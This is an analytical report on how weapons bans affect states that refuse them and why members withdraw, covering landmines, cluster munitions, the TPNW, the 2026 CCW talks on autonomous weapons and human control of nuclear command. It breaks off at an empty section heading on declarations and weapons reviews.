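The TPNW has no trade clause, and one would be of little use to its members. The nuclear-armed states include the world's largest economies, and they build their warheads, missiles and submarines themselves or with help from allies outside the treaty. The main exception is uranium. Kazakhstan, a party, mines about two-fifths of the world's supply, and Namibia, another party, mines roughly a tenth. If both stopped selling to nuclear-armed states, power companies in France and China would have to pay more or find other suppliers. The weapons programmes would barely be affected, since the United States and Russia have large military stocks left over from the Cold War. Kazakhstan would also lose much of its income and anger two powerful neighbours.

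Both treaties that used trade denial had big industrial economies among their founders, and the penalties fell mainly on smaller states. By contrast, the members of a ban without the leading powers usually need the outsiders' markets more than the outsiders need theirs. They could expect to do serious economic harm only if they controlled a product that the leading powers could not easily replace. The few states that make advanced AI chips and the machines for producing them might be in that position.

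## What bans have changed in states that refused them, and why members leave

A ban can seldom put trade pressure on leading powers that refuse it, so its supporters count on slower pressures. They expect the ban to stigmatize the weapon, making governments outside the treaty hesitant to use or sell it and investors hesitant to finance its makers. Allies that have joined the treaty may refuse to help with the weapon. If enough states comply for long enough, the ban may also become customary law. The landmine ban has been in force since 1999, long enough to test some of these claims.

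### Landmines outside the Mine Ban Treaty

Most of the data on the landmine ban come from its supporters. The treaty has no inspectorate, so the International Campaign to Ban Landmines publishes a yearly survey called Landmine Monitor. Its researchers want the ban to succeed, but they also publish many findings unfavorable to it.

The halt in exports is the best evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty affected states outside it. According to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), researchers never conclusively documented one state transferring antipersonnel mines to another between 1999 and late 2024. Nine states outside the treaty, including the United States, Russia, China and India, had formally suspended exports. The treaty cannot have started the halt, because the American suspension dates from October 1992, five years before the treaty existed, but it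 probably helped the halt last. The United States broke the halt in November 2024 by announcing a transfer of mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty and has no right to accept them.

More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, and about 40 have stopped. By 2025, only four of those had stopped without joining the Mine Ban Treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. American policy has changed with presidents. The Landmine Monitor took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, put it back in 2020 after Donald Trump lifted the limits on production, and removed it again in 2022. That year, in wording taken almost directly from the treaty, Joe Biden's administration promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside the Korean Peninsula to do what the treaty forbids. The United States had adopted much of a ban it refused to join, but less than two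 and a half years later the same administration sent the mines to Ukraine.

The second Trump administration reversed earlier American limits on landmines in 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). In March 2026 American aircraft may have scattered antivehicle mines in or near populated areas of Iran. The treaty does not cover antivehicle mines, but the system the aircraft may have used normally scatters antipersonnel mines too.

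Most of the apparent fall in mine stockpiles outside the treaty may be a correction to an old estimate. In 1999 the Monitor estimated that states outside the treaty held about 160 million mines, and it now thinks the total may be below 50 million. But its figure for China alone fell from 110 million to less than five million after China supplied its own number in 2014, which accounts for about 105 million of the apparent fall of 110 million. Outsiders do not know how China counted. The record of the treaty's parties is much firmer, since 94 of them have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

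Few governments lay antipersonnel mines in any one year. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarises the latest Monitor, lists Iran, Myanmar, North Korea, Russia and Ukraine, of which only Ukraine is a party to the ban. Myanmar's forces have laid mines every year since the Monitor began. Landmines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The 1990s figure of 26,000 casualties a year was a rough estimate, whereas the Monitor counts recorded cases, so the exact fall in casualties is unknown.

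Many armies might have given up mines without a treaty. In January 2024 the commander of Latvia's armed forces, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that far more efficient weapons existed and that watching minefields around the clock would take too many soldiers. An army that takes this view loses little by giving up mines. India, Pakistan and the two Koreas, which each have a hostile neighbour across a land border, have kept them. Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the UN in 2024 that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but had security needs that kept them out. The treaty seems to have had much more influence on governments with little need for mines than on those that thought they needed them.

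### Cluster munitions after 2008

Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have kept their promises not to use the weapons and to destroy their stocks. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the convention in 2008. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that 42 parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, about 1.5 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets.

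States outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions have changed much less. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Researchers found evidence of new production in nine countries, including China, India, Russia and the NATO members Poland and Romania. Israel announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped, but it has since signed a three-year contract to supply the United States, according to The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026). In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to send nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey to Ukraine. Companies from Bulgaria, a party to the convention, would take part.

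A government's support for the Convention on Cluster Munitions at the UN has been a poor predictor of whether it will join. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 non-parties, voted for the yearly resolution backing the convention. The United States voted against it for the first time, and Russia also voted against it. Twenty non-parties have voted for the resolution every year since 2021, according to background information from the Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026).

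Thailand is a rough test of whether joining a ban matters more than the stigma the ban creates, because it has joined the landmine ban but not the cluster munitions ban. During its 2025 border conflict with Cambodia, Thailand used cluster munitions, but researchers have not confirmed that it laid landmines. It accused Cambodia, which has also joined the landmine ban, of laying mines, and Cambodia denied it. This single case is weak evidence that membership matters more.

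### Divestment and the nuclear arsenals

Investors can put pressure on a company even if its government refuses to join a ban. Norway's state oil fund excluded Singapore Technologies Engineering in 2002 because it made antipersonnel mines. In 2015 the company said it no longer designed, made or sold them, although Singapore has never joined the treaty banning them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing weak demand and the difficulty of getting exports approved. Both companies could give up these weapons cheaply because they earned most of their money from other products.

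Supporters of the TPNW hoped for something similar. In January 2018, six months after states adopted the treaty, ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees, announced that it would sell its shares in nuclear weapons makers. When deciding whether to exclude a product, ABP considered whether a worldwide treaty aimed to eliminate it. The Dutch government had cast the only vote against the TPNW, so the treaty may have influenced a large investor in a country that rejected it. But in 2006, more than a decade before the treaty, Norway's oil fund had started excluding companies that make parts for nuclear weapons, so some of this divestment would probably have happened anyway.

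Divestment has less effect on nuclear weapons than on mines. When a fund sells its shares, another investor buys them, so the company suffers only if enough investors stay away to make raising money expensive. Companies that build missiles and submarines have long government contracts, and a government determined to have the weapons can cover the higher financing costs. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, several European investors have relaxed their rules on arms companies.

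Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the number of warheads the nine nuclear-armed states had available for use rose from 9,272 in 2017, the lowest in decades, to 9,745 in early 2026. The total including retired warheads fell by 144 in 2025, but only because the United States and Russia dismantled some of their retired warheads. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia enlarged their arsenals that year, and in March 2026 France announced that it would add warheads for the first time in decades. All nine states are modernising their weapons, and many of the allies they protect have taken a larger part in nuclear exercises since 2022.

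Norwegian People's Aid argues that every new member increases the political pressure to disarm, and that the TPNW is gaining members at roughly the pace of the biological weapons ban and the NPT in their early years. Growing arsenals do not refute this, because the world's stockpile also kept rising for 16 years after the NPT took effect before it began to fall. But most of the cuts followed the end of the Cold War and agreements between the two countries with the largest arsenals. No nuclear-armed government has credited the TPNW with reducing its arsenal, so the claim about political pressure is still unproven.

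### Why a persistent objector escapes a new custom

TPNW supporters hope that a growing membership and repeated votes at the UN will eventually turn the ban into customary law. Even if that happens, a state can exempt itself from a new rule by objecting while the rule is still forming.

In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, set out when a state is exempt from a rule it objects to. The state must object clearly before the rule exists, make its objection known to other states and maintain it persistently. The exemption lasts only as long as the state keeps objecting. It does not apply to the few rules from which no state may depart, such as the prohibition of genocide.

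In the best-known example, a dispute over fishing waters, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice in 1951 that Norway could not draw a boundary across a bay more than ten miles wide. The court found that this limit had not become a general rule, and that it would not have bound Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to its coast. Without this principle, a large majority could impose duties on a state that had refused them from the start.

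The United States, Britain and France prepared for this argument. On 7 July 2017, the day states adopted the TPNW, they declared that they would never join and would not accept any claim that it contributed to customary law. They may not need the exemption for persistent objectors. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to find a customary ban on nuclear weapons, although the General Assembly had condemned their use many times by large majorities. The judges pointed to the number of states that still relied on deterrence.

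It is less clear whether a customary rule bans landmines. Thirteen states, including the United States, Russia, India and Pakistan, have never voted for the yearly UN resolution on the Mine Ban Treaty, but abstaining is a weaker objection than denying that a rule exists. Singapore votes for the resolution, yet it told the UN in 2024 that states have a sovereign right to acquire arms for self-defence and that a blanket ban may be counterproductive. A state that leaves a treaty must still obey any customary rule with the same content. No government that has recently left the landmine ban has accepted that such a rule applies to it.

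### What a state must do to leave

| Treaty | Notice | Grounds | If the state is in an armed conflict when the notice ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events that jeopardise its supreme interests | No special rule |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | The same | No special rule |
| NPT | 3 months | The same | No special rule |
| Mine Ban Treaty | 6 months | Any, with a full explanation | It must wait until the conflict ends |
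| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 months | Any, with a full explanation | It must wait until the conflict ends |
| TPNW | 12 months | Extraordinary events that jeopardise its supreme interests | It must wait until it is no longer in a conflict |

Every treaty that allows withdrawal only after extraordinary events, including the TPNW, lets the departing state judge whether they have occurred. The rule that delays withdrawal during armed conflict is therefore the greater obstacle, but it also gives a government that expects a war a reason to leave before the war starts.

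North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and early the next year they asked to see two undeclared sites. North Korea gave three months' notice of withdrawal on 12 March 1993 and suspended it on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. The following year it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The agreement collapsed in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

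On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving. It argued that it had only suspended its earlier notice, so just one day of the three-month notice period remained. Many governments doubted that a state could resume a suspended notice, but even a new three-month notice would have run out that April. The NPT's members have never settled whether North Korea is still a party, and the usual count of 191 parties includes it. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of the first North Korean nuclear test. North Korea had built its plant for extracting plutonium after joining the treaty in 1985, and it kept the plant when it left. Several governments have since proposed that a departing state should return nuclear equipment it acquired as a member, but the parties have not agreed to this.

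### A neighbour outside the ban

Lithuania became the first state to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, after its parliament voted to withdraw in July 2024, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Lithuania exits Convention on Cluster Munitions*. On 18 March, the defence ministers of Lithuania, Estonia, Latvia and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They said threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced on 1 April that it also planned to leave the treaty. Its prime minister said Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for changes in its security. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February.

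Russia has never joined either treaty and has used both weapons extensively in Ukraine. The five governments had condemned its use of mines there. In October 2024 Finland and its Nordic neighbours urged every state to join the Mine Ban Treaty without delay. Less than six months later, Finland announced that it would leave.

The withdrawals went against recent military advice. Kalniņš's forces had recommended in January 2024 that Latvia stay in. In December 2024 Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to leave. Finland's armed forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines critical. In the few months before the ministers' statement, Trump returned to office and briefly suspended American military aid to Ukraine. Mines had not become more effective in that time. The ministers did not cite Trump's return or the suspension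 as a reason, but these events may have mattered to small states that rely on American help, because a government that doubts its allies will want more of the weapons it can make at home.

The new stockpiles could be large. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). The purchase would give Poland more mines than any state except Russia, which has an estimated 26.5 million, and would equal more than a quarter of all the mines the treaty's members have destroyed. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of exporting mines to allies, which would further weaken the restraint on trade.

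A hostile neighbour outside the ban does not always drive a member out. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty and criticised the withdrawals. However, Norway's border with Russia is short and lies in the Arctic, and the Baltic states have much less territory to retreat into. Lebanon joined during a conflict with Israel, which is not a party.

Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war. Instead, it notified the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. It cited Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which in narrow circumstances lets a state escape a treaty after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Ukraine argued that it had joined the ban relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

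The campaign answers that the treaty forbids mines "under any circumstances", permits no reservations and deals expressly with states at war, so its drafters plainly foresaw a war. This is a strong reply. The campaign's claim that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during an armed conflict is less convincing, because that article only leaves open how hostilities affect treaties. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that several states have formally objected to the suspension. Ukraine has continued to make and use mines, some of them 3D-printed and dropped by drones. It also still has more than three million old mines that it should have destroyed by 2010.

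Supporters of the ban make military as well as moral arguments. Tamar Gabelnick, the campaign's director, thinks the departing governments want to show voters that they are doing something. She says they would do better to invest in advanced equipment, because mines cannot stop the drones that dominate the war in Ukraine. But soldiers on foot still have to take ground, and President Volodymyr Zelensky described the American mines as essential to stopping Russian assaults. Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, denies that any antipersonnel mine is safe for civilians. Her objection is stronger because the countries laying the mines would endanger their own people, and civilians made up at least 84 per cent of recorded casualties in 2025.

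The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2025), written by the campaign's researchers, also warned of a "domino effect" of departures. It maintained that Lithuania's exit from the cluster munitions ban had already affected the Mine Ban Treaty. The order of events fits this, but all five states were reacting to the same war and might have left without Lithuania's example. At least 22 parties expressed concern about the withdrawals, though the Monitor judged the public reaction from other parties "relatively muted". Three states joined as the five left, so the treaty now has 162 parties.

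No state has left the TPNW, but the treaty has required little of its members so far, since nearly all had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. Talk of acquiring the bomb grew during 2025 and early 2026 in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, none of which has joined the TPNW. If a member of both treaties decided to build one and gave notice of withdrawal from both, the TPNW would bind it for nine months longer than the NPT.

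## Negotiating a ban on autonomous weapons when military powers refuse

The war in Ukraine, which led five governments to leave the landmine ban, has also made software a normal part of aiming weapons. Many drones there steer themselves for the last 500 metres of an attack, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Such a drone does not count as an autonomous weapon if a pilot has picked the target, but letting the software pick the target too is a fairly small step.

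In November 2026 the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons before armies widely adopted them. Most wanted to, but the CCW works by consensus, and Russia, the United States and Israel objected. The members instead agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

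### A ban on some weapons and limits on the rest

Most supporters of a treaty propose a two-part rule, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has done much to shape. It would ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people, and limit how armies may use all the others.

The law already requires commanders to judge, before an attack, whether it will hit a military target and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The ban on unpredictable weapons follows from this duty, because nobody can make that judgement about a weapon that might strike almost anything or that keeps changing its own targeting software after launch.

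The ban on targeting people addresses a different worry. A sensor can often recognise a tank by its shape and heat, but whether a person is a lawful target is harder to detect and can change. A soldier who surrenders or collapses from a wound is no longer a lawful target, and a farmer carrying a rifle may be a civilian. Campaigners also think it is wrong to let a machine choose whom to kill, however accurate it is.

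For the remaining weapons, ICRC (2026) would allow attacks only on objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks and missile launchers. A bridge or delivery van becomes a lawful target only because of where it is or how an army uses it, which is much harder for software to judge. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) supports limits on the area, duration and number of attacks. Only a human could change the weapon's targets or mission, and operators would need a way to switch it off.

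A major power could join such a treaty and keep many of its autonomous weapons, including the guns that defend ships against missiles. The treaty would therefore be less demanding than the TPNW, which requires nuclear-armed members to eventually give up all their nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine both use drones heavily against individual soldiers, and the ban on targeting people would seriously constrain an army that wanted to automate those attacks.

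### What the experts agreed in September

The CCW had asked a group of government experts to formulate the elements of an instrument by consensus, leaving the instrument's legal nature open. The group's chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a meeting that it had met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

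Its main achievement was a definition of autonomous weapons, which delegations had failed to agree on for more than a decade. A draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, in den Bosch explained that the agreed version classifies a system by what it can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to qualify even if sailors normally fire it by hand.

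He also distinguished between a group of targets and a category. If an officer picks out a particular enemy formation and a drone chooses a vehicle within it, the drone seems to fall outside the definition because the officer determined the group. If the officer tells the drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the definition covers the drone because its software is choosing within a category.

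Negotiators cut back the rules attached to this definition as the deadline approached. A day earlier, in den Bosch had dropped one paragraph because some delegations would not accept the treaty term "shall", and using "should" instead might have weakened existing duties. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records his explanation. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text and removed a requirement that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which cites The Washington Post.

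| Subject | What supporters wanted | The September report |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | A ban | No specific ban, but weapons must be able to comply with the law of war |
| Weapons that target people | A ban | No ban |
| Human control | Detailed limits on targets, area and time | Control and human judgement required, with only some measures listed |
| Changes to targets or mission | Human approval | Left out |
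| Reliability and traceability | Required | Left out |
| Responsibility | Stays with people | Included |

The remaining prohibitions add little, since a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is already unlawful. The ICRC told the September meeting that the report mostly restated general principles and gave too little guidance to the weapons' developers and users. Even so, a treaty drafted outside the CCW could borrow the report's definition, which the United States and Russia have accepted, although both could deny that they had accepted it for that purpose. Türkiye, which makes and exports armed drones, said for the record that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

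### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026 the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved a resolution calling on states to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, with the support of 163 states, according to A News, a Turkish broadcaster. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the committee's vote a year earlier was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The 2025 resolution had asked the CCW only to complete its list of elements "with a view to future negotiations", so more states had now backed a stronger request.

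Opposition has also grown. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in the full Assembly in 2024, according to the United Nations. A year later, six countries voted against, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). None of these resolutions is binding.

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that cites Reuters. Supporters wanted to finish the negotiations within a year.

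Russia led the resistance. It had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings in Geneva. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling and that the Americans were looking for a compromise.

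The United States still opposed a commitment to binding rules. Russia and the United States have argued that the existing law of war is sufficient, according to ThePrint. In September the American delegation asked for a mandate of several years, with subgroups for technical and legal questions and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In November it proposed a five-year mandate, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgement" over the use of force, but Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released the revision by late September.

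Israel also opposed binding rules. It had welcomed the experts' report in September, on the understanding that the report left open what form a future instrument would take.

China's position is less clear. In September it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept, while Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which follows The Guardian, counts it among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one. A paper that China gave the CCW in 2022 suggests why it could take this position without giving up much. The paper called weapons unacceptable if they were lethal, could not be stopped once launched, needed no human at any stage, killed indiscriminately and could evolve beyond what their makers expected. Few armies would want such a weapon. If a treaty prohibited only these, China could support it and keep every system it is likely to build.

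Several democracies also held back. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3. France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, but also that it would work toward any mandate that could gain consensus. Accepting a mandate to negotiate is compatible with preferring a non-binding agreement if France was willing to negotiate something that would not bind it.

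The conference asked the experts to develop an instrument by consensus during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and urged states to find a way to act on the October vote.

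The new mandate is a small advance because the experts will now write an instrument, not just a list of elements for one. But they must work under the same consensus rule that let the United States and Russia cut the September text. Russia will be able to block a binding protocol in 2028, as it blocked the negotiating mandate this year.

Russia would lose little in law by letting others proceed, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. By refusing, it prevents the other members from adopting rules for themselves within the CCW. It presumably also wants to avoid a standard that would make its weapons look illegitimate and could later support a claim of customary law.

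### Why the powers accepted a ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the CCW's members agreed by consensus to a protocol prohibiting laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel later joined it. Armies had not used such weapons widely, but the ban affected real programmes. A Chinese company was offering a portable blinding laser for sale that year, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. The Pentagon changed its policy and cancelled the Army's weapon that autumn.

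The protocol on blinding lasers succeeded partly because it is narrow. It covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the unaided eye or to someone wearing glasses. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy optical equipment, and blindness that results incidentally from such use is not a violation. Rich armies also had a selfish reason to accept the ban, because a poor enemy could blind their pilots with a cheap laser.

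Cheap autonomous drones that hunt people could threaten the soldiers and leaders of the strongest states, as blinding lasers threatened their pilots. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that even criminal groups and individuals could buy or build autonomous weapons. These risks give the United States and Russia a reason to want limits on everyone else, but they may hope to get those limits through export controls without accepting any themselves.

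The laser protocol's narrow definition would be much harder to apply to autonomous weapons. A blinding laser differs from a rangefinder in its power and purpose, whereas a drone that attacks trucks may need little more than new software to attack people. If a treaty prohibited only weapons designed to target people, a manufacturer could sell the drone as an anti-vehicle weapon and the buyer could change the software. The ICRC therefore proposes also prohibiting the use of autonomous weapons against people, whatever their design. That would close the gap, but it would restrict what armies do during battle, which the laser protocol hardly does.

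The laser ban was also easier to accept because it came when few generals had planned around the weapon. Ukrainian and Russian commanders, by contrast, now rely on drones every day, and as jamming improves they have more reason to let drones finish attacks without a radio link. A ban becomes harder to accept as more armies build their tactics around the weapon.

### Taking the treaty elsewhere

Supporters could write a treaty without the refusing powers, as the landmine campaign did in 1997. The General Assembly could call a negotiating conference that decides by vote, and 163 states are far more than it would need. Alternatively, a smaller group could negotiate on its own.

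Article 8 of the CCW lets a majority of members require a conference on a new protocol. Members have not yet tried this for autonomous weapons, but Panama suggested exploring it in September. A majority of the 128 members is 65, and in August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. That would be just enough if they also agreed to use Article 8. Russia would insist that the conference adopt any protocol by consensus, as the CCW always has, so supporters might get a conference that fails to adopt one.

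The best argument for leaving is that the consensus rule affects the content of the rules as well as their timing. The September text lost requirements that many delegations wanted, because two governments would not accept them, and the same could happen again in 2028. Leaving could also be faster, as Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch says that states can agree treaties in 15 months. A vote would open negotiations to the many UN members that have not joined the CCW. Some of them were shut out of the negotiations in Geneva, and Egypt's delegation protested in the hall on the last day.

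Singapore made the opposing case in September. It also hopes for binding rules, but argued that if the states with significant capabilities stayed out, a treaty "would then hardly be considered effective". South Korea wants every major state in the process, and India warned against parallel sets of rules. South Africa's position should worry advocates of leaving the CCW more than India's does, because South Africa wants a negotiating mandate and still cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere. More states therefore support a treaty than support negotiating one outside the CCW.

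Singapore is right that such a treaty would not restrain the armies now using autonomy most. The earlier bans had little effect on states that thought they needed the weapon, and there is no reason to expect this one to do better. Even members near Russia might not stay in the treaty. Ukraine was among the states open to a new protocol, according to Antena 3, but it has suspended its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty, and five NATO members that border Russia have left that treaty. Governments that want mines on their borders will probably also want drones that can recognise attacking soldiers.

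However, the objection is weaker for autonomous weapons than for nuclear ones, which nearly all of the TPNW's members had already renounced. No treaty stops a state from buying autonomous weapons, and many states that lack them could afford them within a few years. A ban that bound 100 such states would close part of the future market before it developed. It would also require their governments to stop private companies from making the weapons, which matters if Hehir is right about how easily criminals could get them.

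An ally of the United States would need a rule on joint operations like the one in the cluster munitions ban. Otherwise its officers might break the treaty by planning an attack with an American unit that uses prohibited drones.

On balance, a treaty by vote would be worth having even without the military powers, mainly because it could slow the spread of the weapons. It is less clear that supporters should start immediately. Two years is a short wait by the standards of these talks, and a deadline might persuade hesitant European states to accept binding rules inside the CCW. But it will do so only if supporters prepare the alternative now and say when they will use it. In Arms Control Today's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*, Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who has led much of this work, similarly argued that the experts should move to negotiations as soon as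 possible while the General Assembly builds pressure.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while delegates in Geneva argued over a mandate. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both sides accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

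This account comes from one side, and the promise it describes is much narrower than the proposals in Geneva. Bessent did not define a "major" operation. A leader who approves an invasion has involved a human in it, even if drones then choose thousands of targets without human approval. A person who glances at a list of targets and presses a button is also involved. Neither government would have to give up a weapon to keep this promise, which probably explains why they could make it while competing so hard. The American delegation in Geneva mentioned the meeting, but the United States still would not commit to a treaty.

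The understanding could still become useful if the two governments wrote it down. They could define which operations need a leader's or commander's approval, and exchange their internal rules on who may give it. They could also agree on how to warn each other if an autonomous ship or aircraft did something its operators had not ordered. Bessent expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be an early opportunity to do so.

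Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, is pessimistic about a larger bargain, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union limited their weapons when they were roughly equal, and that no leading power has ever signed away its advantage in a critical technology to a weaker rival. American policymakers want a longer lead in AI before they negotiate with China, which is a serious obstacle to limits on capability. A rule about who must approve an attack is easier to negotiate because it does not depend on which side has the better software, and both sides gain if the other's machines cannot start a war by mistake.

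### Human control of nuclear weapons

The TPNW's members warned in their declaration of 4 December 2026 that AI in nuclear command, communication and early-warning systems could increase the risks of nuclear weapons. They called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, the Los Angeles Times reported.

Several nuclear-armed states had already made similar statements. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control that decision. Russia did not join either statement.

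Agreement on human control has not made the nuclear-armed states willing to accept rules from other countries. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised human control twice, so it probably objected to the General Assembly's involvement in its nuclear forces.

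The call is therefore more likely to become a joint pledge by the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT than a treaty open to all states. The five would give up little by making the pledge, because their leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves. The TPNW is poorly suited to it, since a protocol on how to command nuclear weapons safely would imply that its signatories could keep them.

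A pledge would have to cover the warnings and recommendations that lead to a launch order, as well as the order itself. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A president with ten minutes to decide depends on the warning system and on officers like Petrov who can question its reports. If AI both detects the attack and recommends the response, a human may still give the order without being able to check the detection or the recommendation.

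## Checking limits on military AI, and what disarming would mean

A government can promise that a human will approve every attack, but inspectors would have little to examine because the promise concerns how soldiers use a machine. A ban on nuclear weapons covers a warhead wherever it is, but most proposals for military AI would allow an armed drone while a pilot chooses its targets and ban it once its own software does. The drone may look the same in both cases.

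### One drone, two modes

A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that arms control has relied on physical measurements like this, and that AI has no equivalent. Researchers can partly trace how a neural network reaches its outputs, but not well enough to settle a dispute between governments.

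Some remotely controlled weapons can already find, track and rank targets and need only an operator's "go". Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making one fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch", and they thought it virtually impossible to prove that the software contained no such option. Even a perfect inspection would soon be out of date. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could update its software after the inspectors left, far faster than it could build a missile.

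*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms agreements concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. Governments have respected some of these, including the ban on blinding lasers, but armies gave up little under that ban. Autonomous drones matter far more to armies, so a government giving them up would want evidence that its rivals had done the same.

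*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) borrows a test from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, under which the evidence can be imperfect as long as other states could detect a militarily significant violation early enough to deny the cheating state any benefit from it.

### Declarations and weapons reviews

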